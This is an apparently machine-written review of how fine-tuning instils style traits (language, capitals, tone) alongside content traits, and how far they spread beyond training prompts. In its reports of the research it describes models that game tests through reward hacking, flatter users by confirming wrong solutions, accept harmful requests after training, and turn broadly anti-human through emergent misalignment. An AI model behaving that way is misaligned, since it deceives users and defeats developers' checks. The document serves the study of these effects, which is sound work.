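# Style traits learned alongside content traits in fine-tuning

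## Style traits, content traits and how training data joins them

Fine-tuning further trains a language model, after it has learned to predict text in general, on a smaller set of examples that show how it should answer. Along with facts and reasoning, each example has a language, a tone and a layout that its author did not set out to teach. The model may keep any of these three traits in conversations where nobody asked for them.

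A single training answer can combine several traits. In one published example, the question is in English and comes from GSM8k, a collection of school maths problems: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer calculates 24 for May and adds 48 to get 72, and it is written in Spanish, entirely in capital letters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a training set of such answers for *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper about keeping one trained habit while suppressing another.

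A model could learn from this example to do sums correctly, reply in Spanish and write in capitals. It could also learn to show its working in two short sentences, repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, end with four hash marks and the bare number, or leave the word "clips" in English. It could learn each of these habits broadly or narrowly. For instance, the example is equally consistent with using capitals for everything, only for maths, or only for questions about Natalia. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on the full set and then gave it unrelated chat prompts, it still answered in Spanish and in capitals, so it had learned something close to the broad version of both habits.

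### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model a prompt and a finished answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that the answer becomes more probable. The quantity that it drives down is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the user's question, $s$ is any fixed text in front of it, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, a token being a word or a piece of one. The sum has no separate term for the arithmetic. The tokens that spell a Spanish verb in capitals enter it on the same footing as the 72. In fact they probably weigh more at first, because a token that the model already expects has a log-probability near zero and adds almost nothing. For a model that can already do school sums, most of the early pressure to change should come from the odd manner of the answer.

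In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that demonstrations teach a behaviour directly, whereas a reward is sparse. A reward can only strengthen what the model happens to produce.

The fixed text $s$ is usually a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's first message, both in training examples and in the finished product. The most common is "You are a helpful assistant", which researchers use as a neutral prompt because it requests no particular trait. Other system prompts give the model a persona, or character, to play. Without such an instruction, a chat model uses its default persona, normally a polite and harmless assistant. Fine-tuning can change this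 default in ways that a later instruction does not fully undo. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests with no system prompt present, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt that instructed the model to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the model before fine-tuning under the same prompt.

Fine-tuning sometimes shifts a model's default behaviour much further than the training examples would suggest. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or odd examples. In the standard case, a model that learns to write insecure code starts to express anti-human views. Tan and colleagues produced the same effect with answers that express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A matching set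 with popular tastes did not produce it. They measured misalignment by asking eight open questions a hundred times each and having an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric, rate the replies. So what a model learns from its examples can include an inference about what sort of character would have written them.

### Telling style from content

A style trait is a habit in how a model writes, and a content trait is a habit in what it asserts, advises or does. If an editor could remove a trait from an answer without changing any of the claims or advice, it is a style trait; otherwise, it is a content trait.

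Researchers already use versions of this test. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), on the failings of LLM judges, includes prompts that tell a model to change only a text's style, keeping its core meaning and any factual errors. In *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), human raters gave each rewritten sentence one score for how much its style had changed and another for how well everything else had been preserved. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has a good example in two passages, one polished and one plain. Both argue that a founder whose company has reached positive cash flow may still not be earning a living wage, but only the polished one has a rhetorical question, a section heading and a reference to the Holy Grail.

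Capitals pass the test most easily. A program can lower-case Natalia's answer and the total is still 72, though capitals occasionally carry meaning, as in "Polish" and "polish" or in variable names in code. A fixed reply language also passes if the translator is competent. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) includes an example about farm irrigation, written in Spanish capitals. The arithmetic is intact, but the acres in the question have become "parcelos", apparently a garbled form of the Spanish for a plot of land.

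Verse is a little harder to separate from content. An editor can turn an explanation of compound interest in rhyming couplets into a paragraph of prose, but metre and rhyme tend to force out qualifications, so the poem may already lack a caveat that the prose needs. (If the user asked for a poem, the verse is part of the request.) Whether an editor can replace technical vocabulary without changing the meaning depends on how many words are allowed. "Heart attack" can replace "myocardial infarction" without adding words, but a fair paraphrase of "statistically significant" takes a sentence, because "important" doesn't mean the same thing.

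Confidence can involve both style and content. A brisk tone and a lack of preamble are style, since an editor can change them and keep the claim. But "this will work" and "this will probably work" are different claims, so a habit of saying one when the evidence supports the other is a content trait, even if the wording barely changes. The literature does not classify confidence consistently. *One Agent to Serve All* (2025), which describes an assistant that imitates the voices of many official accounts, includes "degree of authority" among its style labels. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examines excessive hedging, and its prompt for making a model display a given behaviour throughout an answer also requires the answer to stay accurate. With hedging, these two requirements can conflict, because adding "perhaps" often enough makes a correct answer non-committal.

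Warmth can also be either style or content. In a reply about a lost parcel, cutting "I'm sorry to hear that" loses no information, but cutting "I'm sure it will turn up" removes a prediction. The rewriting test can't show whether training a model for the harmless kind of warmth also produces more of the unfounded kind, so that question needs an experiment.

Flattery is a content trait, although it can look like style in training data. In the training set that Zhao and colleagues used for it, the user always proposes a correct solution to a maths problem, and the model praises the user before solving it. Removing the praise would remove nothing false or useful, so each example taken alone passes as style. At test time, however, the users' solutions are wrong, and the researchers count how often the model confirms them. Confirming a wrong solution is a false assertion, and no edit can remove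 it without changing what the response claims. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* defines the trait as the affirmation of users' false claims, and holds that a repaired model must also supply the right answer, since merely ceasing to agree leaves the user uncorrected.

In practice, rewriting a text's style can change its content, even for traits that are separable from content in principle. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models restyle users' messages in the voices of invented people while keeping the request the same. A lenient LLM judge rated the intent as intact in 96.6% of cases. Under a stricter label that also counted added or dropped details and changes of scope, about three in four messages kept exactly the same request, although nearly all kept its core. The line between style and content therefore depends partly on where the person checking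 draws it.

### Leakage and conditionalization

Research on this subject mostly studies trait pairs, which are two traits that appear in the same training data. Usually one is the desired trait, which training should instil, and the other is the undesired trait, which it should not. In Natalia's answer, either trait could be the desired one, because a developer might want the capitals but not the Spanish, or the reverse.

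Leakage is the appearance of a trained trait under prompts that do not ask for it. For example, a model asked about train times might answer in capitals, which is stylistic leakage, or recommend a risky investment, which is content leakage. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues use the word only for undesired traits. They measure leakage as a rate averaged over several families of prompts, ranging from no system prompt to system prompts that forbid the trait. They exclude prompts that request the trait, because a model that writes in capitals on request is following instructions.

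Conditionalization is the tendency of a trait to become tied to a pattern in the training prompts. Riché and Warncke call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait substantially more when the pattern is present than under a diverse set of prompts without it. The pattern can be meaningless, such as a fixed sentence about the planet Venus. Riché and Warncke report that even the invisible markers around a system prompt can serve as the pattern, so a model trained under many different system prompts may still behave differently when a tester removes the system prompt.

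Zhao and colleagues put a number on nearly the same thing, which they call narrowness:

$$\Delta(s_{tr}) = B(s_{tr}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

$B(s)$ is the average score for the behaviour under prompt $s$, $s_{tr}$ is the training prompt, and $S$ is the set of other prompts that do not request the behaviour. Suppose a model writes in capitals in 90% of its replies under the training prompt and in 20%, on average, under the others. Its narrowness is 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points. The trait is strongly conditionalized but also leaks, so the two terms are not opposites. A narrowness near zero is ambiguous by itself, because the trait may show up under every prompt or the model may never have learned it.

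Testers who overlook conditionalization can mistake a hidden trait for an absent one. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) trained some models with methods meant to keep out an undesired trait. One such model's trait score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training, while an unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Part of the apparent protection therefore depended on the system prompt used in the test.

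### How real data joins the two

The Spanish capitals dataset is artificial, but Tan and colleagues made it in an ordinary way. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate each GSM8k solution fully into Spanish and fully into capitals. An LLM judge scored the maths in each result for correctness from 0 to 100, and they discarded anything below 90. The style was uniform because they used the same instruction every time, and any dataset in which one prompted model writes all the answers will have some uniform style, even if nobody requests one.

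Traits can also enter training data by accident. Riché and Warncke's irrigation example begins and ends with bracketed notes, in Spanish capitals, marking the start and end of the string. Tan and colleagues' prompt template puts similar notes in English around the text to be translated, so the translating model presumably translated the notes along with the text. A model trained on the result can learn to write the notes too. Models prompted to write with certain traits also don't always do so. When Riché and Warncke asked a model for answers that were both French and playful, only about three in four were in French.

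Doan and colleagues deliberately use a prompted model to write the assistant's replies in roughly 1.24 million conversations. The model's system prompt describes the user, and the pipeline stores each conversation without that prompt. A model later trained on the data therefore sees the style of the replies but not the instruction that produced it. Because the style follows each user's own way of writing, the new model can learn to link it to the user's messages. If every hidden prompt had asked for the same playful tone, the replies would be playful however the user wrote, and the new model could learn playfulness as its general way of answering.

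Human writers who share a house style have much the same effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and tried to keep a uniform tone suited to a helpful assistant. Many of these answers first acknowledge the question. They also filtered replies from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, dropping those written in the first person or outside a set range of lengths, and changed the opening "This article" in how-to articles to "The following answer". Early trials had suggested that a consistent format improved the model. They also proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with the strong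 form of that hypothesis, unless a malicious character counts as a format.

Where no house style exists, annotators' individual habits show up in the data. One of the profiles in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) contains instructions for a model to imitate a particular annotator by labelling cautiously and using phrases like "it's not clear". A model that copies this annotator's explanations picks up both the cautious judgement and the wording, because they come from the same person.

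A product with a personality usually gets its own training examples. In *One Agent to Serve All*, a model labels each account's existing questions and answers on twelve points of style, and the majority label on each point becomes that account's profile. If an insurer's account always uses emojis, its data contains no insurance answers without them, so a model trained on that data always sees the style and the subject together.

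Training on rewards joins traits even when nobody has written a model answer, because a single score for a whole reply also rewards its incidental traits. Forum upvotes have this problem. Zhou and colleagues picked their Reddit examples by hand because witty or sarcastic comments there often get more votes than informative ones. LLM judges can have the same weakness, as the title of *Style Outweighs Substance* suggests. In the best-known product case, which Zhao and colleagues cite, an OpenAI chatbot brought up goblins in unsuitable conversations after training had rewarded creature metaphors under a nerdy persona.

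Developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones, and those outputs carry the old model's style even if nobody asked for it. Traits can pass on without being visible in the data. In studies of subliminal learning, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to take on a trait, have it produce data on an unrelated subject, and train a "student" model on that data. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teachers produced strings of numbers and the students' data omitted the instruction, so someone searching that data for a bad habit would have seen only numbers. The experimenters then checked how far each student had recovered a trait concerned with, for instance, animals or months.

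### Why filtering fails when every example shows both

Deleting the examples that show an undesired trait works for mixed traits, which appear in separate examples within one dataset. Tan and colleagues built such a dataset, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French; deleting the Spanish half leaves a usable French dataset. Co-occurring traits appear together in every example, so filtering out one removes all the data. Deleting the answers in capitals from the Spanish capitals set, for example, also deletes the Spanish and the correct sums. Dymkiewicz and colleagues make the same point about a set of helpful French answers in capitals, from which a developer wants only the French. Filtering still leaves too little data when only a few examples lack the undesired trait. If 95% of 5,000 answers show both traits, only 250 answers remain.

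A filter must also know what to look for, and nobody screening Spanish maths answers for errors would have thought to list stray brackets.

The alternative to deleting examples is rewriting them, and how hard that is depends on the kind of trait. If the trait is one of style, a clean version of every answer exists by definition, and only the effort of producing it varies. Removing capitals takes almost no effort, while changing the language takes another pass through a translator, which risks introducing more parcelos. Content traits are harder to remove. To take the flattery out of an answer that praises a wrong solution, someone has to work out the right one.

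## The trait pairs used in experiments and what ordinary fine-tuning learns from them

Styles are easy to add to a set of answers and to remove, so an experimenter can combine one with almost any other trait, fine-tune a model on the result, and see which of the two appears in its answers to unrelated questions. Most published pairs therefore include at least one style, most commonly writing in capital letters.

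Researchers make the training data in two main ways. One is to rewrite existing answers, as Tan and colleagues did with GSM8K. The other is to ask a model for answers that show both traits and then fine-tune on those answers without the request, so that the model learns to show the traits unprompted. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the second method in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They added a line such as "Write a playful and brief response" to user instructions from the web, gave the result to GPT-4.1 mini, and fine-tuned the same model on its answers. They had 3,372 instructions and kept half of them for testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and Warncke, repeats the design with about 10,000 instructions and other traits.

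| Trait pair | Kind | Model | Source and data | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish + capitals | Two styles | GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B | Tan and colleagues: translated GSM8K solutions | For GPT-4.1, LLM judge for both; a trait counts above 50 out of 100 |
| Spanish or French, half each | Two styles, mixed | GPT-4.1 | Tan and colleagues: translated GSM8K solutions | LLM judge for each language |
| French + playful; French + capitals | Two styles | Qwen2.5 | Riché and Warncke: answers from a model prompted for both traits | Trait scores on held-out instructions |
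| Poetic + sceptical | Style and content | Qwen2.5 | Riché and Warncke: answers from a model prompted for both traits | Trait scores on held-out instructions |
| Playful + brief; empathetic + playful | Mostly style | GPT-4.1 mini | Wichers and colleagues: answers from a model prompted for both traits | LLM judge, 0–100 |
| French + capitals | Two styles | Qwen2.5-7B | Dymkiewicz and colleagues: 5,000 answers, each with and without capitals | Share of letters in capitals; LLM judge for French |
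| Confidence statements + poetic prose | Content and style | Llama-3.1-8B | Dymkiewicz and colleagues: 5,000 answers, each with and without the poetic style | LLM judge for both |
| Evil, hallucination or flattery + capitals | Content and style | Qwen2.5-7B; the evil pair also on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B | All answers in capitals, half of them with the content trait | Pattern match for capitals; LLM judge for the rest |

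GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is no longer new, and the open models in these experiments are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

### Two styles, or a style and a content trait

Spanish with capitals and French with capitals each combine two styles. French with playfulness does too, as long as the playfulness stays in the tone. These pairs are the easiest to interpret, but they are also the furthest from what developers usually worry about, which is what a model claims or advises.

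The poetic and sceptical pair is closer to that worry, since a sceptical answer questions claims that another answer would accept. The pair of confidence statements and poetic prose is also closer, because saying how sure the model is makes a claim, so the desired trait is content and the undesired trait is style. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reverse this in their finance pair, where the desired trait is technical terminology, which is mostly style, and the undesired trait is risky financial advice. Two more of their pairs combine content with content, or nearly so: historical context with dangerous advice about extreme sports, and a self-introduction with flattery.

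The training data for the pairs that join capitals to evil, hallucination or flattery is unusual in that it contains equal numbers of ordinary and harmful answers, all written in capitals. Only half the examples therefore show the harmful trait, and a good filter could keep the other half. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) has similar pairs, one joining capitals to hate speech and another joining them to flattery. Its hate-speech prompt is an instruction to answer the user's request and also include at least one hateful sentence about a real group. Hate speech is a content trait here because such a sentence makes an assertion.

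### Why capitals, languages and verse

Writing in all capitals has three advantages as a style trait. Models rarely write whole replies this way unprompted, so any increase is easy to notice. A program can convert a finished answer to capitals without changing the wording. It can also count the capitals, so the score doesn't depend on grading by another model.

Papers measure capitalisation differently. Dymkiewicz and colleagues use the share of a reply's letters that are upper case, which gives ordinary prose a score slightly above zero because sentences begin with capitals. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as capitalised if at least 80% of its alphabetic tokens are upper case and it has at least five such tokens. A reply that starts in capitals and drops them halfway scores about 0.5 on the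 first measure and zero on the second, so rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Tan and colleagues didn't count at all in their main experiment. They asked GPT-4o how far a reply was in capitals, from 0 to 100, and did the same for Spanish. Their score uses the judge's probabilities for all its possible ratings, not just the one it would have printed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

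Here $p_k$ is the probability that the judge gives to the number $k$. If it puts 0.6 on 100, 0.2 on 0, and the rest on words that aren't numbers, the score is 60 / 0.8 = 75. If the total probability on numbers is below 0.25, the rating counts as failed. The rubric also ends with an instruction not to miss "any harmful cases", which makes no sense for Spanish and presumably comes from another rubric. This probably didn't harm the ratings, because the traits are so obvious.

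Language is nearly as easy to score in a paragraph of text, but harder to score in a single word. For a finer measurement on Qwen2.5-7B, Tan and colleagues wrote ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and compared the model's log-probabilities for "WATER" (English in capitals) and "Agua" (ordinary Spanish). One question asks for the opposite of yes, which is "no" in both languages, so it tests only capitalization.

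An LLM judge has to rate poetic style, because a program that looks for line breaks and rhymes would miss the "poetic prose" in the Dymkiewicz dataset, which may have neither. But a judge's rating of one trait can rise because a related trait is present. Wichers and colleagues met a form of this problem with their empathetic and playful pair, since playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. Brief answers are not especially likely to be playful. Traits that naturally occur together are a poor test of whether training can separate them, because successfully training one will also increase the other. Spanish and capitals have no such tendency to occur together, which is another reason they are popular.

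### Flaws in the data

In Riché and Warncke's French and playful pair, only about three quarters of the prompted model's answers were in French. A student that copies this data perfectly will therefore also answer in French about three quarters of the time, which a reader expecting 100% could mistake for weak learning. The dataset also pairs the two traits less consistently than its name suggests. If the answers that weren't in French were still playful, about a quarter of the examples were playful without being in French.

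The French contains grammatical mistakes. The published sample answer, on criticisms of Joyce's *Ulysses*, has "essayer de attraper" instead of "essayer d'attraper". The student is therefore trained on flawed French, and a judge that checks only whether a reply is in French will not detect the mistakes.

*Shifting the Gradient* uses a cleaner version of Spanish with capitals, made by collecting Qwen2.5-7B's own Spanish answers to 4,681 harmless prompts and converting them to upper case with a program. This avoids the stray brackets and garbled words of a translator. It also changes what the student has to learn, since the student would already produce these words when writing Spanish.

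Adding a style trait to a text can also add content, though converting it to capitals does not. One variant of the evil, hallucination and flattery datasets uses source citations in place of capitals, and a language model inserted the citations. Some of the sources may have been fictional, in which case the experimenters were adding hallucinations to the data while trying to measure hallucination.

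Fine-tuning the same model on the same data twice gives somewhat different results, because the order of examples and other random choices vary. Riché and Warncke ran each condition once. Tan and colleagues ran each condition three times, as did Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Three runs are better than one but still leave small differences in doubt.

### Why the loss rewards both traits

Splitting the fine-tuning loss into a part for style and a part for everything else shows why the model picks up the styles.

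Let $y$ be a training answer to the question $x$, and let $s$ be its style. Anyone who has the answer also knows its style, so the probability of $y$ is the probability of writing in style $s$ at all, times the probability of this particular answer given that style. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(s \mid x) - \log p(y \mid s, x)$$

The style term splits again in the same way. For an answer in Spanish capitals,

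$$-\log p(s \mid x) = -\log p(\text{Spanish} \mid x) - \log p(\text{capitals} \mid \text{Spanish}, x)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that before training the model answers an English maths question in Spanish once in 100 times, and that one in 1,000 of its Spanish answers is in capitals. Spanish then adds 4.6 nats (natural-log units) to the loss and capitals add 6.9, for a total of 11.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability of one in 100,000. This added loss would be zero for a model that always answered in Spanish capitals.

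Training pushes on both traits, and at the start it pushes about equally hard. To see this, treat each trait as having one dial, $z$, the log-odds that the model shows it, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the loss along that dial is

$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{dz} = -(1-p)$$

For Spanish at $p = 0.01$ the slope has size 0.99, and for capitals at $p = 0.001$ it has size 0.999. The push on either trait fades only as that trait becomes nearly certain; at $p = 0.9$ it is down to 0.1. Learning Spanish does nothing to reduce the 6.9 nats for capitals. (A real model has billions of weights and no such dials, and a change that helps one trait may help or hurt the other.)

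The term for everything else, $-\log p(y \mid s, x)$, may well be larger than 11.5 nats for a long answer, because there are many ways to word a correct solution. But the wording differs from one answer to the next, so much of what the model learns from the problem about Natalia's clips doesn't help with one about irrigation. The style term is the same in every example, and a single general change to the model removes it from all of them. When a model trains on its own answers, as in the Wichers design, it already assigns the wording a high probability, so style makes up more of what is left to learn.

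Most of the loss from style falls on the first few words. Natalia's answer opens "NATALIA VENDIÓ". Her name shows that the answer is in capitals, but only the verb shows that it is in Spanish. After that, more Spanish in capitals is the likely continuation. The total loss is the same whether one multiplies the probability of Spanish by the probability of capitals given Spanish, or the probability of capitals by the probability of Spanish given capitals.

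The mixture of Spanish and French works differently, because no single habit fits all the data. Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers in Spanish, with French otherwise. Half the answers are in each language and nothing in a maths question says which to expect, so the average language cost is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log q - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where it is 0.69 nats. A model that always answered in Spanish would have infinite loss on the French half of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data should therefore produce a model that chooses between the two languages separately for each reply, using each about half the time. By the same calculation, the student in the French and playful pair should settle near 75% French.

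This doesn't show whether the model will use the habits outside maths, because a model that used them only for maths would have an equally low loss.

### What models learn without any countermeasure

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals outside maths when Tan and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat conversations. When Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment, both traits were close to their maximum on maths questions held back from training.

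Qwen2.5-7B learned both traits from only 2,000 examples, each used once. In the published results, one trait rarely appeared without the other. Under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which was also the training prompt, 1% of replies were in English capitals and 3% were in ordinary Spanish. With "Be concise" added to the prompt, the rates were 2% and 0%. At least 96% of replies therefore showed both traits or neither.

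The model may have learned two separate habits, each strong enough to appear nearly every time, or a single habit of writing Spanish in capitals. The training data never shows capitals without Spanish, so it is consistent with both explanations, and so is a count of how often each trait appears. It would be more informative to ask the fine-tuned model for an answer in English and check whether it still writes in capitals. The traits are at least separable in principle, because models trained with an inoculation prompt can end up with one and not the other.

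The Spanish and French mixture came out near the prediction. GPT-4.1 answered UltraChat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, so it had stopped answering English questions in English. The tilt towards Spanish is a little larger than the five or six points that chance would usually produce in 300 replies (three runs of 100 prompts). The original model may already have favoured Spanish, or the results may have varied more between training runs than between prompts. Still, 60/40 is far from the other plausible outcome, in which the model settles on one language and drops the other.

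Wichers and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning taught brevity along with playfulness, even though the prompts in training and testing asked for neither. The student could already write brief, playful answers, and fine-tuning only changed what it did by default.

The Dymkiewicz results are harder to read on this point because of how Dymkiewicz and colleagues report them. To average over different pairs, they rescale each undesired trait so that 0 is the original model and 1 is a model with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that all show both traits:

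$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{original}}{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{original}}$$

If the original model wrote 3% of its letters in capitals and the fine-tuned model wrote 93%, a third model that wrote 48% would score 0.5. This scoring is a sensible way to compare countermeasures, but it sets the result of ordinary fine-tuning to 1 for every pair. The averages therefore can't show whether capitals spread more readily than, say, risky financial advice.

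In the two Dymkiewicz pairs that contain dangerous advice, ordinary fine-tuning with a few clean examples mixed in also caused substantial emergent misalignment. The researchers measured this with 48 open-ended questions unrelated to the training task. Training a model on the evil answers in capitals also raised its scores for hallucination and flattery, although the dataset's builders had not deliberately included either trait.

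## Why a learned style stays with its training prompt or spreads beyond it

The system prompt in the training examples makes a large difference to how far a habit spreads, which the training loss alone doesn't determine. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the style also appeared under "Be concise". However, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent.

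### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the characters a chat model can play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had argued in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its original training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Persona Hierarchy Model builds on this idea, with the Assistant as a default persona that stays partly active when a system prompt assigns another role. A model playing a weary detective would get some of its behaviour from the detective, a local persona, and some from the Assistant.

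If so, whether a learned style spreads depends on how far the training prompt moves the model from its default. Under "You are a helpful assistant", the model is nearly its default self, so fine-tuning changes the shared part and the new style appears under other prompts. Under a prompt that assigns the role of a homunculus, fine-tuning can change the homunculus and leave the Assistant mostly unchanged.

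In an early observation, an unmodified Qwen3-4B still refused about a quarter of harmful requests when its system prompt ordered it to accept every request. Its default persona may have caused these refusals, but a model with only 4 billion parameters may also just follow instructions imperfectly.

### Narrowness on a small grid

Zhao and colleagues record how often a trait appears in a grid, where each row is a separately trained model and each column is a test prompt. From this grid they calculate narrowness, the gap between a trait's rate under its training prompt and its average rate under the others. In the invented grid below, three models have learned to write in capitals, each under a different system prompt.

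| Training prompt | Capitals as assistant | Capitals as librarian | Capitals as ship's captain | Narrowness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 90% | 80% | 70% | 90 − 75 = 15 |
| Librarian | 40% | 85% | 30% | 85 − 35 = 50 |
| Ship's captain | 10% | 20% | 90% | 90 − 15 = 75 |

All three models learned the habit about equally well under their own training prompts, but only the first uses it under nearly all prompts. The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts this ordering if a ship's captain is further from the default persona than a librarian.

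### The test on 120 models

To check the prediction, Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between each system prompt and the default. They put each prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text and recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal activity, at the last token of the input. Averaging over the passages cancels most of what is particular to each one and leaves what the prompt contributes. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between this average and the average with no system prompt, taken over a band of middle layers. They measured it before any fine-tuning, so it is a forecast of what training will do.

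They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, using 15 prompts per behaviour, to produce 120 models. Most of the prompts assigned a role, such as a merchant or an amnesiac, and one was a string of random tokens.

Two of the behaviours are style traits. For the first, Qwen3-4B answered 10,000 varied requests under an instruction to always include the word "goblin", and the experimenters trained on the answers that complied. When asked the time in Perth, for instance, it cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Deleting the goblin from an answer would usually lose nothing. The second style trait is brevity in mathematical reasoning, trained on short solutions that reached the right answer. The other two behaviours, flattery about maths solutions and reward hacking, are content traits. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the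 problem.

Narrowness tended to increase with distance from the default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. Both figures are averages over the four behaviours, so neither is a result about style alone, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the strength of the relation differs between behaviours. They recommend using distance to rank training prompts, not to estimate how far a particular habit will spread.

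The correlation could also arise without any shared character, if habits spread between prompts that the model processes in similar ways. The vector for a prompt reflects anything the prompt changes, including the expected language or length of the reply, and even the random string has a vector. A prompt close to the default is probably also close to most other prompts, so this kind of spread would produce the same correlation.

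Kwon and colleagues tested something closer to this plain similarity by training Qwen2.5 models on foreign-language maths answers in capital letters, under the system prompt "You always capitalize your responses." This is an inoculation prompt, an instruction to show the undesired trait, used during training and removed afterwards. They then asked the models general chat questions under 20 system prompts, including requests to write like a town crier or a royal herald, to see which prompts brought the capitals back.

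The prompts that most often brought out the learned style were those whose hidden states most resembled the training context's. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.92 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity of meaning, as scored by a separate text-comparison model, correlated weakly and negatively, at −0.24 and −0.19. This isn't very surprising, since "Do not write in uppercase" is close to the training prompt in subject but asks for the opposite.

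The 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it looks. For capitals, the most predictive layer was at the very end of the network, where the hidden state just before a reply largely encodes the reply's first word. A state there that resembles the training context may only reflect that the model is about to write a capital letter. For emergent misalignment, the most predictive layers were nearer the middle, so this objection applies less strongly.

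### Which tokens carry the habit

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to study what a habit depends on inside the model, which a correlation can't show. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same input, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's at one layer and only at selected tokens. If the habit weakens, the replaced activations were helping to produce it.

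They patched either the tokens of the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or the reply marker, which opens the assistant's reply and is identical under every system prompt. For narrow goblin habits, patching the system prompt removed much of the habit and patching the reply marker did little. For the goblin habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which spread widely, patching the reply marker removed much of the habit and patching the system prompt did little. Reward hacking depended more on the reply marker in most models. In one model, patching the reply marker at a single layer cut the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

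Patching is an intervention, so it shows that these activations contribute to the habit, but not that they represent anything like a persona. A habit that appears under every system prompt can hardly depend much on the wording of any one of them, so narrow habits should depend more on the system prompt's tokens whether or not the model contains a hierarchy of characters.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

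The more demanding test is to change how far a prompt is from the default and see whether habits learned later spread differently. Zhao and colleagues first did this indirectly, by training a model on one behaviour with no system prompt and then on a second under a role prompt. When both stages taught the goblin behaviour, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

That drop overstates the effect, because the final score includes goblins from both stages. After the first stage alone, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its replies under the other prompts. The second stage raised this by about 22 points, to 68.0%. Without the first stage, the same second stage produced goblins in only 0.4% of replies under those prompts. So the first stage did make what the model learned in the second stage spread, but most of the goblins under other prompts were already there before the second stage.

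Using pairs of different behaviours avoids the double counting. Flattery learned after goblin training was less narrow, at 7.4 points instead of 20.7, and the goblin training also moved the role prompts' vectors towards the default. Developers commonly fine-tune in several stages, so how far a persona's quirks spread may depend on what the model learned before the persona.

The second intervention changes the distance more directly. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to reproduce, under the prompt for a nerdy, playful mentor, the answers it would give with no system prompt. They used 8,000 passages of web text unrelated to the four behaviours. They then taught the model the behaviours under the mentor prompt as before. For comparison, they also matched the mentor to other roles, and matched two roles unrelated to the mentor to each other.

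| Preparatory training | Mentor's distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Flattery narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Two unrelated roles matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

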